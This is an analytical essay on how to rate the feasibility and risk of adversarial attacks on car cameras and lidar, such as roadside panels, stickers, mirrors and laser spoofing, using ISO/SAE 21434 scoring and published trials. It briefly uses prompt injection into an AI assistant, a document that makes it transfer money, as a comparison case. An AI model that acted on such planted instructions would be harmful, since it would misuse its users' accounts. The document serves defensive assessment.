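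This reply works for some crude attacks on the brake. Buses carry advertisements with pictures of people, and a developer who makes the brake ignore these also makes an attacker's photograph less useful. But the attacker can choose the picture's size, position and angle, and may well pick a combination that has never appeared on a bus. The ordinary hazard analysis covers this attack only if the developer has deliberately tested such combinations.

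### One attack, many copies

Cars of the same model usually carry the same network, so an attack that works on one should work on the others. Suppose a group spends $100,000 developing a panel that fools the braking system, and each copy costs $200 to print and put up. If the group publishes the design, other people can carry out the attack for $200 without the group's skill. An assessor who excludes the attack because it takes extreme effort has overlooked the people who could copy it.

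The panel also keeps working until the manufacturer fixes the weakness, which may take time. In the think-tank analysis *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, Herpig (2019) points out that some deployed models may have no direct channel for updates. Evtimov and colleagues found that updates could be slow even for online systems. If other software relies on a model's stored outputs, engineers may have to run the old version alongside the new one until enough new data exists, which leaves the weakness open in the meantime.

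Even when an attack can be reused, however, somebody has to put up each panel and risk being seen. Berghoff and colleagues note that attacks are expensive to scale when they need physical presence and allow little automation. Reuse also helps the manufacturer, who is more likely to notice 1,000 panels than one and can protect every car with a single fix. Evtimov and colleagues recommend leaving the main model unchanged and surrounding it with separate defences that engineers can change quickly.

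Reuse is therefore most dangerous when an attacker can deliver the attack remotely with almost no effort, as when emailing instructions to a language model. The panel is an intermediate case, because an attacker must go to the roadside to place each copy, but one copy can then affect thousands of passing cars.

### What the rest of the system can prevent

Even an attack that fools the model every time may do little harm. In an earlier version of their survey *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) insist that safety is a property of a whole system, not of an algorithm. A bank's lending model can be sensitive to adversarial examples and still be safe to use if an employee double-checks its decisions. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about a cheque altered so that a cash machine's network reads too large an amount. The alteration only leads the bank to reverse the payment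 sooner, when a teller sees that the image doesn't match the recorded amount.

A developer might allow full braking only when the radar confirms the obstacle, and otherwise permit a brief, gentle slowing. The panel on its own would then cause only a jolt. An assessor can check this without making any adversarial examples, by replacing the network's output with the worst possible one and observing what the car does. If the result is tolerable for every output the network could give, the assessor doesn't need to know whether fog or an attacker would cause the error.

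The drawback of this safeguard is that the car will also brake only gently when the camera correctly sees a pedestrian whom the radar has missed. Some functions, such as reading speed limits, have no second source because radar can't perform them. For those, the developer can limit the harm only by restricting what the car may do based on the camera alone.

### The German office and NIST

Berghoff and colleagues concluded in 2020 that well-trained systems often perform robustly in natural conditions, but that attacks were "much more problematic" because poisoning and evasion had no reliable countermeasures. They accept part of the sceptics' case by treating the resources a successful attack requires as the best guide to whether it is realistic. Like Raff and colleagues, they expect attackers to prefer methods that need fewer resources until defenders block them.

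Valentin relies partly on keeping the model secret, but Berghoff and colleagues advise assessors to treat as little as possible as secret and to use white-box tests as a worst-case estimate. A developer can follow both approaches by keeping the model secret but not relying on that secrecy in the safety case.

The office has since issued practical guidance, at least for language models. Paganini (2025), in *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, reported in November 2025 that the office had published a guide to countermeasures for developers and IT managers. According to the guide's summary, reposted by the crime-prevention congress Deutscher Präventionstag, evasion attacks will probably evolve as fast as the models. On its website, BSI lists how to demonstrably protect AI systems against AI-specific attacks as a question still under extensive research.

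The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar view. In its taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, separate predictive systems, such as the brake's detector, from generative ones, such as chatbots. They then classify each attack by its stage in the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. Here is how the roadside panel and the poisoned photographs of stop signs fit:

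| | Roadside panel | Poisoned sign photographs |
|---|---|---|
| System type | Predictive | Predictive |
| Stage | Operation | Training |
| Goal | Integrity: a false vehicle report | Integrity: a wrong label for signs with a yellow sticker |
| Access needed | A place within the camera's view | A website from which the developer collects images |
| Knowledge needed | Anything from almost none to full | Which website the developer uses |

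Other attacks in the taxonomy aim to make a system unavailable, extract private information or misuse a generative model. The row on access is the most useful to the assessor because it shows what the developer would have to control to rule out the attack.

Vassilev and colleagues state that attacks have been "demonstrated under real-world conditions" and are becoming steadily more sophisticated and damaging. Demonstrations prove that attacks are possible, but not that criminals commonly use them. Vassilev and colleagues add that the impact may also depend on weaknesses in the infrastructure around the model, which supports the sceptics' point about severity. They do not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends too heavily on the application.

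## Whether a deliberate attack can be given a likelihood

The conclusion of the access argument is that the likelihood of an attack is negligible, and the cost argument requires a value for p, the share of inputs that are attacks. An assessor using either argument has to estimate how often people will attack.

For ordinary failures, safety engineers can work from physics and operating data. For example, they can run memory chips hot until some fail, then calculate the failure rate at normal temperatures. The estimate remains valid because the causes change little from year to year. An attack, however, requires somebody to decide to carry it out, and that decision may depend on money, a grudge or a video that explains how to do it.

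Some researchers put in a number anyway. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, define a model's risk as its average loss across the conditions it will meet. The developer divides these conditions into scenarios, such as clear weather, rain and attacks, and tests the model in each. The overall risk is

ρ = α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … + αₙρₙ,

where ρᵢ is the average loss in scenario i and αᵢ is the likelihood of that scenario. The likelihoods add up to 1. Developers can measure the losses, and Schwerdtner and colleagues did something similar for 20 image classifiers, which they tested against rain, fog, noise and three kinds of attack. But the likelihood of an attack is an assumption. In one of their examples, a car drives in a city where there is a 0.1% chance of an adversarial change to a street sign.

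The calculated risk depends heavily on the likelihood assigned to an attack. Suppose that each misread sign counts as a loss of 1, and that the network misreads one in 1,000 ordinary signs and nine in ten altered signs. If 0.1% of signs are altered, the risk is 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.9, or about 0.0019. It rises to 0.0100 if the share is 1% and falls to 0.0011 if it is 0.01%. Testing the network can't show which share is right. The framework is still useful for comparing two networks, because one that does better in every scenario has the lower risk whatever the likelihoods are.

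### Rating effort instead

Security engineers usually rate how hard an attack would be instead of estimating its likelihood. Under ISO/SAE 21434, they rate the feasibility of each attack path as very low, low, medium or high. The standard doesn't prescribe a rating method, but an annex gives three examples, which Breier and Hou compare in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026).

The simplest example considers only the attacker's route, rating an attack over a network high and one that needs physical access very low. The second uses a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scheme for rating software flaws. Breier and Hou show that a physical attack can score at most 0.91 on this formula, while the "very low" band extends to 1.05. Both methods therefore rate every physical attack very low, however weak the design. An assessor who classes the roadside panel as a physical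 attack must rate it very low, even though the attacker never touches the car.

The third method, called attack potential, comes from the evaluation manual for the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. The analyst scores five factors and adds up the points. Breier and Hou and *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduce the same example values from the automotive standard:

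| Factor | What the analyst judges | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time to find the weakness, then develop and apply the attack | Up to 1 day 0; up to 1 week 1; up to 1 month 4; up to 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Skill of the attacker | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge | How restricted the necessary information is | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
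| Window of opportunity | Access to the target | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Tools for the attack | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

An attack can take a lot of work and still rate high. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) gives an example in which an expert spends 14 days on an attack step with standard equipment, public information and unlimited access. The step scores 10 points, well inside the "high" band.

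The points for time jump from 4 to 17 once the work takes more than a month. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) lists 10 points instead of 17 for work that takes up to six months. This seven-point difference is wider than the whole "medium" band, so an assessor should check which version of the scale a developer has used.

### Three attacks on the same scale

The scores below are illustrative judgements, and another assessor could reasonably change any of them. They assume that the attacker is the first to try the attack and does not own the target.

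| Factor | Pixels altered inside a car's camera data path | Printed panel at the roadside | Document sent to an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 6 months: 17 | Up to 1 month: 4 | Up to 1 week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Difficult: 10 | Easy: 1 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
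| Total | 40 | 15 | 4 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium | High |

An attacker who wants to alter the pixels has to learn the data format of the camera link, build a device that changes frames as they pass, and fit it to the victim's car without the owner noticing. The panel requires a large printer and a car of the same model for trials, but no inside information or access to the victim's car. The document requires the victim's email address and an account with a similar assistant for testing different wordings.

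The ratings for the pixels and the document are both fairly robust. If the work on the pixels took only a month, the total would be 27 and the rating would still be very low. Even if the attack on the document took an expert a month and required restricted information, the total would be 13 and the rating would still be high.

The panel's rating is much less stable. If the attacker borrows the test car and the assessor counts all the equipment as standard, the total falls to 11 and feasibility becomes high. If development takes two months instead of three weeks, the total rises to 28 and feasibility drops from medium to very low. Nobody can say with confidence which of these times is right for a skilled person, yet the choice could decide whether the developer analyses the panel at all.

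Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, scored published attacks on vehicle cameras with a modified version of this method. One attack injects false image data into the connection between the camera and its processor. They judged that it requires several kinds of bespoke equipment, a group of experts and access within 10 centimetres. Those three factors alone add up to 27 points, and the attack received the lowest of five risk levels. The attacks that used printed images or stickers were rated level 2 or 3.

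Their modifications show how much depends on interpretation. Kühr and colleagues leave out elapsed time, and they base the window of opportunity on the distance at which the original researchers tested the attack. They also give 11 points to any attack that its inventors developed with full knowledge of the model. If the panel came from such a white-box experiment and kept its other scores, it would get 22 points even with elapsed time left out, and its feasibility would fall from medium to low. But a real attacker might manage with a substitute model instead. Breier and Hou recommend rating knowledge as public unless there is evidence that the attacker needs controlled information and can't recover it from another unit of the same type.

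### From a feasibility rating to a decision

The analyst then combines feasibility with impact. ISO/SAE 21434 has an example matrix, which *Risk Assessment Graphs* reproduces, with 1 as the lowest risk and 5 as the highest:

| Impact | High feasibility | Medium | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Major | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

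Needless braking on a motorway could kill someone, so its impact is severe. The panel therefore has a risk of 4 and the altered pixels a risk of 2. The document's risk depends on what the assistant can do. If the assistant only writes summaries, the impact may be negligible and the risk 1, but if it can make payments, the impact may be major and the risk 4.

A severe risk therefore doesn't fall to the lowest level even when the attack's feasibility is very low, and the developer must still choose whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain it. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly reduce risks from level 3 upwards, and *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) also treats level 3 as a dividing line. Most developers would presumably retain the risk from the pixel attack, which is at level 2. When they retain a risk on the basis of assumptions,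 they record the reasons as a "cybersecurity claim", which they can monitor for changes. The assessor can then agree to leave the attack out of detailed analysis.

The difference between levels 1 and 2 is a matter of convention. Kühr and colleagues number impact and feasibility from 1 to 4, multiply them, rescale the product to a maximum of 5 and round it. For severe impact and very low feasibility, this gives 4 × 1 ÷ 16 × 5 = 1.25, which rounds to 1. The standard permits either approach.

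A threshold at level 3 can also miss serious weaknesses when the feasibility rating is too crude. Breier and Hou assessed a model gateway, the computer that passes messages between a car's internal networks. An open debug port, a connector that engineers use to read a chip's memory, gave access to a secret key shared by every vehicle of that type. The two simpler methods rated the attack's risk at 1 because it requires physical access to the port, while the points method rated its feasibility as high and its risk at 4.

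### A joint assessment for driving networks

Few safety cases put attacks and ordinary failures through the same process. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, propose a way to do it for the camera networks of highly automated cars. They begin with one description of the system, then carry out a safety analysis based on ISO 26262 and a security analysis based on ISO/SAE 21434 side by side. They apply both to five weaknesses of neural networks:

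- poor performance on unfamiliar scenes;
- heavy demand for computing power;
- lack of explainability;
- physically implausible outputs;
- lack of robustness.

Their first table compares these weaknesses with eight standards and technical reports and the EU's AI Act, and they conclude that these documents don't fully cover the weaknesses. The second lists what an attacker might target and how. The third rates hazards by severity, exposure and controllability (whether a driver could prevent the harm), and the fourth rates threats by impact and feasibility. Adversarial inputs appear in both the hazard and threat tables, so the safety team and the security team can't easily both overlook a panel.

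The safety analysis still doesn't provide a likelihood of attack. In ISO 26262, exposure means how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Motorway driving is common, so its exposure rating is high whether or not anyone has put up a panel.

These are four of the threats that Pavlitska and colleagues rate:

| Threat | Feasibility, with the reason given | Risk | Proposed treatment |
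|---|---|---|---|
| A crafted object in the scene | Medium: physical access | High | Robust training, detection |
| A sticker that makes the network see a vehicle as empty road | Medium: needs physical proximity | High | Physical robustness, adversarial training |
| Manipulated images uploaded to the training data | High: easy injection | High | Monitoring of the dataset's integrity |
| An object that makes no sense in the scene | Low: detectable if monitored | Medium | Plausibility constraints |

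The rating for the crafted object matches the panel's 15-point score, but both are judgements, and their agreement doesn't make either one a measurement. Pavlitska and colleagues don't score the five factors individually, so an assessor can't tell how close the crafted object came to another band. They acknowledge that they assigned the risk levels by their own judgement, without incident data or checks by several experts. Some ratings also depend on conditions that the developer would have to meet. The last threat is hard to carry out only if the car has a monitor that detects such objects, and poisoning is easy only if outsiders can upload images to the dataset.

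### An earlier method based on expert votes

In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) had eight experts rate attacks on commercial machine-learning systems. The researchers first listed what different attacks require, such as access to the model file, the ability to submit inputs, or control over what a sensor sees. The experts then compared these requirements in pairs. For example, they judged which is harder to obtain, control over what a sensor sees or a dataset similar to the training data, and rated how much harder on a nine-level scale.

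Comparing every pair quickly becomes impractical, since 20 items make 190 pairs. Bitton and colleagues used the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare items only within small groups, then compare the groups. Four groups of five need only 46 comparisons. The process converts the answers into weights, and an attack's severity score is a weighted average over its attributes. The process also checks each expert's answers for contradictions, such as rating A harder than B, B harder than C, and C harder than A. Experts whose answers were too inconsistent had to revise them.

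The experts considered access to the deployed model file the hardest to obtain, and control over sensor data one of the easiest. Two kinds of black-box evasion were among the attacks with the highest severity scores. In one, the attacker sees only the system's decisions, and in the other, the attacker practises on a substitute model. Poisoning scored relatively low despite its impact, because the attacker has to alter the training set.

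Pavlitska and colleagues, by contrast, rated poisoning as highly feasible because they assumed that the attacker could upload images. The two ratings are compatible if they refer to different input channels. An assessor therefore can't apply either paper's general rating for "poisoning" to a particular system.

### How far assessors agree

Bitton and colleagues also measured agreement among their experts with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. If m people each rank n items, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each item's total of ranks and the average total, then

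W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

They obtained 0.75, which they call strong agreement. With eight experts and no tied ranks, this means the average correlation between pairs of experts' rankings is (8 × 0.75 − 1) / 7, or about 0.71.

This is encouraging, but W measures only agreement on order. Suppose one assessor gives three attacks 4, 10 and 13 points, and another gives them 14, 20 and 25. They rank the attacks identically, so W is 1, yet the first rates all three as high and the second rates them as medium, low and very low. The experts were also ranking general attributes of attacks, and it may be harder to agree on the points for a particular panel and car.

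Industry reports are less favourable. Breier and Hou cite a 2022 paper by Greiner and colleagues, written from a supplier's perspective, which found that the points method gives inconsistent results that often don't reflect reality. Analysts differed most in how they understood the window of opportunity, partly because the score depends on which attacker they have in mind. For the same attack on a car's electronics, Breier and Hou give 0 points to an owner who works on his own car and 10 to a stranger who has to remove a part and put it back unnoticed. They haven't measured whether their own, more explicit rules make analysts agree more often.

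Assessors who disagree about points can still check whether one attack "dominates" another. Breier and Hou say that it does if it requires no more of any of the five factors and can cause all the same damage. The harder attack then adds nothing to the risk as long as the easier one remains possible. Dominance is therefore a precise test of the argument that there are easier ways to do the same harm. Dropping an object from a motorway bridge scores no higher than the panel on any factor, but it doesn't dominate the panel because it can't keep affecting cars for weeks.

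### The first attack and the copy

Elapsed time includes the time it takes to find a weakness and develop the attack, and only the first attacker has to do all of that. Breier and Hou give the example of an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a chip skip a security check at startup. The attack scores 27 points, or very low feasibility, for a first attacker with unlimited access. It scores 11, or high feasibility, for a follower who has the published procedure and the same equipment, even though the chip is equally resistant.

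The panel's score changes even more. Someone who downloads the finished design needs a day, a print shop and a place by the road, which adds up to 1 point instead of 15. With severe impact, the risk rises from 4 to 5. The score for the pixel attack, which had seemed safe to exclude, also changes if someone publishes plans for the device. A proficient attacker following them might need a week and specialised equipment. The knowledge would be public, but getting into the victim's car would still be difficult. That comes to 18 points, so feasibility is medium and the risk rises from 2 to 4.

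Smart card evaluators already score inventing an attack separately from repeating it, but ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't make this distinction. Breier and Hou recommend rating hardware attacks by the effort needed to repeat them, unless there is evidence that each new target requires the full effort again. They also point out that rating an attack's feasibility "very low" amounts to claiming that the design is highly resistant, whether or not anyone has tested it. Their method gives the developer no credit for resistance until the required evidence exists.

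This may be too strict for a panel that nobody has yet managed to make, since there is nothing to copy. A reasonable compromise is to record both scores, the first for how hard the attack is to create and the second for what the developer will face if somebody succeeds and shares the result.

### Motive

The Common Criteria define attack potential as effort expressed in terms of an adversary's "expertise, resources and motivation", as quoted in *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014). None of the five factors scored in the points table covers motivation.

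There are good reasons to leave the attacker's motive out of the score. An engineer can test how long it takes to open a camera housing, but not how many people hold a grudge against the manufacturer, and a developer who wants to exclude an attack can easily persuade himself that nobody would bother. But without motive, attacks with very different likelihoods can get the same score. A document that makes an assistant transfer money and one that makes it write a silly poem might both score 4 points, though the first can earn the attacker money, which gives him a reason to send it to thousands of people.

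### Why feasibility is not a probability

The expected number of harmful attacks in a year is the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the chance that a success causes harm. Feasibility ratings measure, in points, the effort an attack needs to succeed. Attacks that need little effort may well attract more attempts, but no formula converts points into attempts per year. Dropping an object from a bridge takes so little effort that it would score about 1 point, yet on most bridges nobody does it on any given day.

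The points don't behave like probabilities either. An attack that scores 10 isn't twice as likely as one that scores 20, and the step from 13 to 14 changes the rating while the step from 14 to 19 doesn't. *Risk Assessment Graphs* avoids the word "probability" because nobody can compute the rating statistically. The terminology in other standards can mislead. *Risk Assessment Graphs* describes a railway specification, CLC/TS 50701, in which analysts rate a system's exposure and vulnerability from 1 to 3, add the two and subtract 1. The result runs from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", although the calculation includes no count of attacks.

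An assessor can connect feasibility with a safety target by working out how many attacks the target allows. Suppose that a million cars with the emergency brake each drive 400 hours a year, and that the safety case permits one collision from needless braking per 100 million hours. The fleet is then allowed four such collisions a year. If a panel on a busy motorway causes two collisions before somebody removes it, two such panels a year use up the allowance, leaving none for collisions caused by fog, glare or worn signs.

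The developer must then defend the claim that there will be fewer than two successful panels a year across the whole fleet. That claim may be credible if each panel takes an expert months of work and nobody can reuse the design, but it is much harder to believe if anyone can download the design and have it printed in an afternoon.

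## How much effort it takes to fool cameras and other sensors

Researchers have been testing printed images on cameras for about a decade, so an assessor can use their results to judge how hard a roadside panel is to make. The difficulty depends first on how the attacker reaches the network.

### Changing the data or changing the scene

An attacker can change the data inside the system, for example in the pixel buffer that Willers and colleagues describe, but must break into the system to do so. Changing the scene instead requires only access to a place within the sensor's view. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) studied road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* partly because an attacker with no control over a vehicle's systems may still be able to alter the objects that the vehicle relies on.

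A few attacks fall between the two. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that goes on the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to alter each object they want the network to misclassify. They don't have to break into any electronics, but they do need physical access to each victim's camera. An attacker can also shine a laser into a sensor from the roadside, which doesn't require touching the car but takes more equipment than a printer.

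The claim that attacks take extreme effort applies well to the first route but has little bearing on the second, where the difficulty is making an object that still fools the system when a real camera films it from a moving car.

### The dispute over stop signs

The best early evidence that fooling cameras is difficult came from Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They attacked YOLO, a widely used detector. (A detector finds objects in a whole scene, while a classifier only labels an already cropped image.) They altered 100 photographs of stop signs so that YOLO would miss the signs, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

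Changing the pixels directly with one of the three methods cut the detection rate from 11% to zero. When the signs were printed and viewed from 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. From further away, the camera could not pick up the fine pattern that had worked when the pixels were changed directly.

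Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and got the rest of that sequence right. They concluded that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would still recognise the stop sign. However, they didn't build such a car, and the detector already missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so the attack had few correct detections to prevent at that distance. They also hadn't designed their patterns to work as the distance changed, and they left open whether anyone could.

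Eykholt and colleagues searched for a single pattern that would fool the network on many photographs of a sign, taken from different distances and angles, rather than on just one. They confined the pattern to a few patches that look like graffiti and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. With black and white stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier reported a 45 mph speed limit from all 15 test positions. When they drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, it made the same error in 84.8% of the sampled frames, so a majority vote over those frames would usually have been wrong too.

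But these attackers had trained the network themselves and knew everything about it. They filmed with a phone and cropped every image by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the success rate against this network fell to 70%. No car acted on any of the readings, so the experiment showed little more than that distance and angle aren't a reliable defence for a classifier.

Researchers then disputed whether the attacks could fool detectors. In October, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the new stickers did not. By December, five months after *NO Need to Worry*, three of its four co-authors, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, had fooled two standard detectors, partly with physical objects (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017). Their attacks needed large changes, but that does not stop an attacker who can pass the changes off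 as graffiti.

### Attacks on production cars

All of these attackers used research models that they could inspect. A carmaker's network is secret, so an attacker has to design a pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that printed speed-limit signs designed this way could consistently mislead a commercial car's camera system in real driving conditions, even though the attackers had no knowledge of the model inside.

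In the broadest test so far, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to hide signs from four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs, which makes five targets.

They tried three sticker attacks on each target: a version of Eykholt and colleagues' method adapted to detectors, a 2019 method by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 method by Jia and colleagues. They designed each attack twice, once on each of two publicly available detectors, and drove past each of the 30 combinations three times.

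| Attack method | Success on unfamiliar research models, as first published | Success on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 combinations |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, each on all three passes, and both involved the stop sign and the same car. The other 28 failed every time. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original publications, and the method with the best published results performed worst.

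Poor reproduction of the attacks doesn't explain the failures. Nobody had released the code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three methods with advice from their inventors. Against the models they were designed for, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, close to or better than the published figures.

Three passes is a small sample, though. If the passes are independent, an attack that works 63% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing all three. Wang and colleagues doubt that more passes would change the results, because each pass already gives the car several chances to read the sign. They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems generous, since it treats one model as representative of a whole brand.

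The 6.67% figure is an average over designs and cars. It isn't an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who can test first will discard the designs that fail. On the vulnerable car, two of the six stop-sign designs worked every time. Testing 12 attack signs and two ordinary ones took a little over two hours per car, in a rented or borrowed vehicle. The same attacker would have found no working design for the other four targets.

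The effort depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who only needs some car to miss a stop sign can try several models until he finds a weak one. If he needs a particular car to fail, he may have to develop a new attack, and most of that work is expert labour rather than printing.

The test conditions also limit what a developer can conclude. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on a car park roof on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when it should have, and did not test whether any car drove differently as a result.

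### How a car's memory changes the odds

One reason for the failures may be that cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they passed the location.

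This makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car passes through m stretches of road in which it could read and memorise a sign, and an attack succeeds in each stretch with probability x. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed in every stretch. To plant a false one, it has to succeed only once. If the stretches are independent, the chances are:

- hiding a sign: xᵐ
- making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

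If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five independent stretches, a hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time because it must work in all five, while a false sign succeeds about 97% of the time because it only has to work in one. A false sign with a 20% chance of working in each stretch would still fool the car about 67% of the time.

Wang and colleagues recalculated the success of published hiding attacks in this way, using outdoor tests of printed signs on research models. The adapted version of Eykholt and colleagues' attack fooled its own target model in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success was only 6.6% when memory was included. The attack worked almost every time beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, so an approaching car would nearly always read the sign. Zhao and colleagues' method had an estimated success on unfamiliar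 models of 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for faking one.

The formula probably exaggerates both effects. The sign and the light stay the same from one stretch to the next, so an attack that works in one is more likely to work in the next. Memory also can't fully explain the results on real cars, because the one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, while the car that two attacks fooled had memory.

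The scoring may also miss dangerous attacks. Wang and colleagues count a stop-sign attack as a failure if the car displays the sign at any point before passing it. But an attack that hides the sign until the car is 20 metres away may leave the driver too little time to stop, because a car at 35 mph covers that distance in about 1.3 seconds.

The result about fake objects is more worrying for the emergency brake, because a panel that causes needless braking does so by making the system detect a vehicle that isn't there. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so their study doesn't give a success rate for the panel. The brake may also follow a different rule, such as acting only after it has detected a vehicle in ten consecutive frames. The panel would then have to work in all ten, which is harder. An assessor should therefore ask how long a detection must last before the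 car brakes, and how long the system keeps the detection afterwards.

### From a wrong reading to a wrong manoeuvre

A car can also recover after its network makes a mistake. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), the main finding of *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) was that attacks that made a detector miss its object more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on the vehicle once the test included tracking, planning and control. These results support Willers and colleagues' earlier point that fooling a network doesn't necessarily change what the car does.

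Tracking doesn't fully protect a car, however. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking made attacks harder, but that carefully crafted examples still worked.

How well the rest of the system protects against an attack seems to depend on the attacker's goal. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested complete driving programs in CARLA, a driving simulator, and scored the attacks by their effect on the journey, such as leaving the lane or not finishing the route. Other modules sometimes kept a fooled model's steering commands from reaching the wheels. Attacks that made the vehicle stop often worked on several driving programs, while attacks with other goals needed more tailoring to each one. Needless stopping, the failure that concerns the assessor of the brake, is among the easier failures to cause, at least in simulation.

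More ambitious attacks have so far been tested physically on a smaller scale. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack meant to lead a self-driving car to a destination the attacker chooses, using patterns on a screen carried by the vehicle in front. The physical trial used a small model vehicle called a Donkey Car, with a phone as the screen. Developers of full-size cars can learn from the idea, but the trial is weak evidence about how a production vehicle would respond.

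### Lidar

Many self-driving cars also use lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Fooling it with false pulses is one case where the effort was high. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that simply firing pulses at the sensor never produced a false obstacle in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. A real car reflects many more points, over a much wider angle, than the researchers could fake.

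Attackers have since found better targets than the obstacle detector. Some cars work out their position by matching lidar scans to a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a way to choose the roadside spot from which false pulses disturb this matching most. In trials on real ground vehicles, the attack shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, for all three matching algorithms tested. Such an error could send a car off the road, but the trials measured only the error in position.

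Older versions of this attack often failed in cities and indoors, where the sensor has plenty of real features to match. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, overcame much of this difficulty by varying the false pulses over time. They also found a fairly inexpensive defence, in which the car compares the lidar's estimate of its movement with that of its inertial sensors. These sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and most autonomous systems already carry them. In the paper's tests, this check detected the attack and reduced the drift.

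Laser attacks still need specialised equipment and skill. To attack a moving car, the device must find the lidar and keep the beam on it. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built such a device for high speeds and long distances. But when they tested hiding an obstacle from a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, they kept the vehicle to 5 km/h to avoid damage. They ran the test at night on a private road, with a licensed person driving.

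Mirrors are a much simpler way to attack lidar than lasers. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect the lidar's own beams, creating phantom obstacles or hiding real ones. The attack needs no electronics or custom parts. In physical experiments, the mirrors disrupted Autoware's perception of its surroundings, and the researchers then used a simulator to explore the dangerous driving that could follow. An assessor who excludes lidar attacks because laser equipment is hard to build would miss this one.

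A successful lidar attack does not necessarily cause a crash. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces how hiding an object from the lidar can lead to a crash and lists the conditions required. The car must give the lidar priority over its other sensors, the attacker must sustain the attack almost without interruption, and the hidden object must be close and moving. A developer can check the first condition from the design alone.

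### Drones and aircraft

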